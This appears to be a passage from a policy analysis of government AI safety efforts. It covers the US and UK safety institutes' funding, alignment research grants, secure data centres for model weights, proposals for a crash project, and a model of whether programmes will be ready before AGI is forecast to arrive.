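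The American body started half a year later with far less money. The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and Congress gave it up to $10 million the following March. In November 2024 the institute published its first test of a model, run jointly with the British institute on a version of Anthropic's Claude. That was about 13 months after the announcement, the same interval as in Britain, and eight months after the appropriation. The Americans may have saved time by learning from their British partners.

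Britain's initial sum was about 12 times as large, although it covered more than one year. The extra money doesn't seem to have produced the first results any sooner, but it did pay for growth, and AISI now has over 100 technical staff. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, has stayed small. Members of Congress noted in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that the latest appropriation gave it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that inadequate. Jay Obernolte, the congressman sponsoring a bill to make the centre permanent, told a hearing that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

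More money would not immediately produce more testers. At the same hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources but said that testing experts can easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also lists slow hiring, and rules that require officials to sell investments that could bias their work, as obstacles to recruitment.

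A testing body can also stop publishing results. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to have CAISI resume publishing its findings on the most advanced models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter cited the centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Officials may still see unpublished results, but companies and outside researchers cannot use them.

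### Grants for alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants on 20 February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

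The alignment grants took seven months from launch to award, which is quick. The Commerce Department took 25 months to make its first chip factory award, though the sums were far larger. The average alignment grant is about £450,000, and roughly one in 13 applicants won one.

For these grants, first capability would be the date when AI developers can apply a method that the research produced, rather than the date of the award. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to Stanford researchers who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable but do not yet know whether their technique works at a useful scale. If a typical project lasts two years, most results will come in early 2028, about two and a half years after the launch, and companies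 will then need time to adopt whatever works.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the fund for that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who missed the first round, or who need more money to continue, therefore cannot count on a second.

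### Buildings that protect a model

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for weights. No AI company has reached the highest, Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable national intelligence services.

IFP proposed a national sprint to reach that level, with the White House coordinating agencies over two to three years. The agencies would study feasibility, build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones, and then build full-scale facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale facilities and outside partners would run them, as with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

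RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center used only for inference, which means running trained models. It would have isolated sections and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry. RAND considers this possible today with proven technology. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger version $277 million to $345 million.

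In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of an industry task force on Security Level 5 said it aimed to make that level available to American companies within three years. The target has since loosened to 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a special effort the protection will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research, when a stolen model would be most valuable to a rival.

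A reasonable guess is that a pilot facility would take two to four years. Bristol's modular data centre shows that the building can go up quickly, but nobody has yet combined RAND's proven parts in one working site. Fitting old parts together can take a long time, as NASA found with the Space Launch System. A full-scale facility would also need a site and a great deal of electricity.

### A single crash project

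The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In May 2023, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would bring leading researchers together to solve the technical problem of safe AI. They would have to finish before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* gave such a project five functions. Under one, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on shared safety rules. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, called for much more funding for neglected approaches to alignment.

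Other plans would put AGI development itself under government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for such a project. One priority is to keep checking whether the project is on track to solve alignment.

Critics of a state-run race to AGI worry most about how other countries would respond. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reported that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a US national project very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its goals, because other governments would see it as a weapons programme, but it also says that a single project would be easier to slow down later than several competing companies. These objections apply much less to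 a project that funds only safety research and publishes its findings.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect precedent for a crash project on alignment because it began with a well-developed theory. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938. The Army took over the bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, just under three years later. According to *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online discussion of the analogy, the theory of the uranium bomb was so solid by then that planners could work out most of the timetable by dividing the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed by the rate at which a plant could separate it. Alignment has no such theory, so its planners cannot make that calculation. The Human Genome Project may be a closer precedent, since it spent about 100 months on maps and technology before it could start its sequencing pilots.

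The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that a second Manhattan Project is not feasible and that the government should act more as a security partner to companies. The Warp Speed model fits part of the problem, since the government could back several alignment methods at once, as it did with vaccines. But those vaccines were nearly ready and trials could test them, whereas researchers have no agreed way to show that a much more capable AI system is safe.

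### The chance of being ready in time

A safety programme that arrives after the danger may be worth little. A simple model makes this explicit:

value = benefit × chance that the programme is ready before it is needed

The benefit is what the programme would be worth if it arrived in time. The chance depends on the lag and on a forecast of when the need will arise. If a forecast gives a probability *q* that the need arises within *m* years, and the risk is the same every year, then a programme with a lag of *L* years has this chance of being ready:

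chance = (1 − q)^(L/m)

The late forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 after polling a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance by the end of 2039, 13 years from now, so *q* = 0.2 and *m* = 13.

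The early forecast comes from Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which reported that Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years. Hassabis gave no probability, so the model assumes an even chance of AGI within two and a half years (*q* = 0.5 and *m* = 2.5).

With a four-year lag, for example, the early forecast gives 0.5^(4/2.5), or 33 percent.

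| Forecast | Ready after 1 year | Ready after 4 years | Ready after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late (expert panel) | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| Early (Hassabis) | 76% | 33% | 11% |
| Equal weight on both | 87% | 63% | 49% |

How long a programme takes to deliver results depends roughly on what the state funds. A testing team takes about one year. A new round of grants could plausibly take four years, including the time companies need to adopt the results, and so could a secure pilot facility that runs into some trouble. Apollo took eight years, and a crash project that began without a theory could take longer.

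Under the late forecast, the lag hardly affects the choice, because an eight-year programme needs only 13 percent more benefit than a one-year programme to be worth as much. Under the early forecast, the eight-year programme needs seven times the benefit, and a four-year programme needs 2.3 times. A government that gives the forecasts equal weight should not dismiss slow programmes, since even an eight-year one has about an even chance of arriving in time. The model leaves out cost, but in practice a treasury would compare value per pound, which further favours testing teams because they are cheap.

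The two forecasts define AGI differently. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed testing for it by asking whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. An AI system could meet Hassabis's definition years before it met the panel's, which explains part of the gap between the dates.

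A safety programme may be needed before either event, because companies may first automate their own research, which could make AI improve faster than testers can follow. IFP notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given March 2028 as the target for a "true automated researcher". If a safety programme is needed by then, one funded now would finish just in time if it took a year, but too late if it took two.

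The recent record supports the early forecast more than the late one, although the early one needs adjusting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. The midpoint of that range is twice their estimate. If Hassabis's forecast is doubled to five years, a programme that takes one year has an 87 percent chance of being ready in time, compared with 57 percent for one that takes four years and 33 percent for one that takes eight. Eighteen months of near-term forecasts are limited evidence about a milestone as broad as AGI, but they are a good reason not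 to plan on 2050 alone.

### Faster research, late arrivals and haste

AI may shorten the lag. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. If research takes half of a four-year programme and AI halves the research time, the lag falls to three years, and the chance of being ready under the early forecast rises from 33 to 44 percent. But the same progress would probably mean that the results are needed sooner. If the point at which AGI has an even chance of having arrived moved from two and a half years away to two, the chance of being ready would fall back to 35 percent. AI also does little to speed up legislation, security vetting or the building of power lines. IFP cites a Department of Energy review that found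 new American transmission projects take about ten years on average.

The second objection matters more for the model. A late programme can still be useful, because dangers will continue after the first AGI, and other developers will build similar systems later. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models trail the American leaders by around eight months, so a defence that misses the first dangerous model may still be ready before criminals have one like it. If a late programme keeps a share *r* of its benefit, then:

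value = benefit × [chance + r × (1 − chance)]

With an assumed *r* of 40 percent, the early forecast gives values of 85, 60 and 47 percent of the benefit for lags of one, four and eight years. The one-year programme is then worth less than twice as much as the eight-year one, instead of seven times as much. The right *r* depends on what is bought. Testing staff who arrive late keep most of their value, since each new model needs testing. A vault completed after a thief has copied the weights protects only later models. An alignment method that arrives after people have lost control of a powerful system might be worth nothing.

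Haste can also waste money, as it did on some of Warp Speed's vaccines and on the Army's unusable headsets. In the model, cutting a lag from four years to three adds 10.5 percentage points to the chance of being ready under the early forecast and 1.6 under the late one. For a programme with a benefit of £1 billion, that justifies spending up to about £105 million to save the year under the early forecast, or £16 million under the late one.

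The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. This is a commercial loss, so the figure would not apply to a secure government site, which does not sell anything.

Governments could also give safety programmes more time by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, has proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments could enforce that, even an eight-year programme would be ready with five years to spare. Enforcement would need technology to check what other countries' data centres are doing, and IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. The agreement would therefore depend on another programme that would itself take time to deliver. IFP prefers a more limited plan,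 in which governments would slow only the riskiest automated research once it passed an agreed threshold.

### Shortening the lag

The record of earlier programmes most clearly supports using mature methods. An unfinished chip delayed Aurora, while Isambard-AI used chips already on sale. RAND's narrow design for a secure data centre follows this rule better than the sprint IFP published, in which researchers would bring new security hardware to at least level 5 on the technology readiness scale, two levels below what GAO calls mature. A government could build the narrow site first and keep the harder research separate, so that problems in the research would not delay the site. However, a mature method may not address the main danger. Officials already know how to test a model for hacking skill, but they don't know how to prove that a more capable model will follow instructions.

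Renting or borrowing saves the most time where it is possible. The American research computing pilot opened within three months on borrowed machines, and AISI gives its alignment grantees credits for commercial cloud computers. IFP suggests that companies lend hardware for verification experiments, since one rack of advanced servers can cost over $3 million. This works for research, but a government cannot rent Security Level 5 protection because nobody sells it. Relying on AI companies is also risky for a body that tests their products, since a company that disliked the results could withdraw its help.

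Authorising a programme in advance helps only if money and staff follow. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would write CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding. Congress passed a law to plan the national AI research resource and then never fully funded it. A legislature could also appropriate money that an agency may spend only when AI passes a stated threshold, applying to funding the "if-then" approach that IFP recommends for safety rules. In the meantime, the agency could choose a site, secure its power supply and negotiate contract options. Oak Ridge similarly prepared its power supply early. The hiring authority for AI experts that the America First Policy Institute proposes would also be worth having before an emergency.

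A new government can cancel a programme even after money has been paid out. Commerce cancelled the national semiconductor centre before it had opened. President Trump revoked his predecessor's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure after six months, according to New America. In Britain, Isambard-AI survived a change of government, helped by a signed supply contract. The AI Safety Institute, which already had staff and results, also survived. A new safety programme is therefore more likely to last if it signs its main contracts early, delivers something small within the first year and has more than one funder, as the Alignment Project does. Legislators should still keep a way to stop a failing programme. Commerce gave up much of that power when it removed Intel's milestones. A contract for a secure data centre could pay for each working stage and allow cancellation only when the builder misses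 one.
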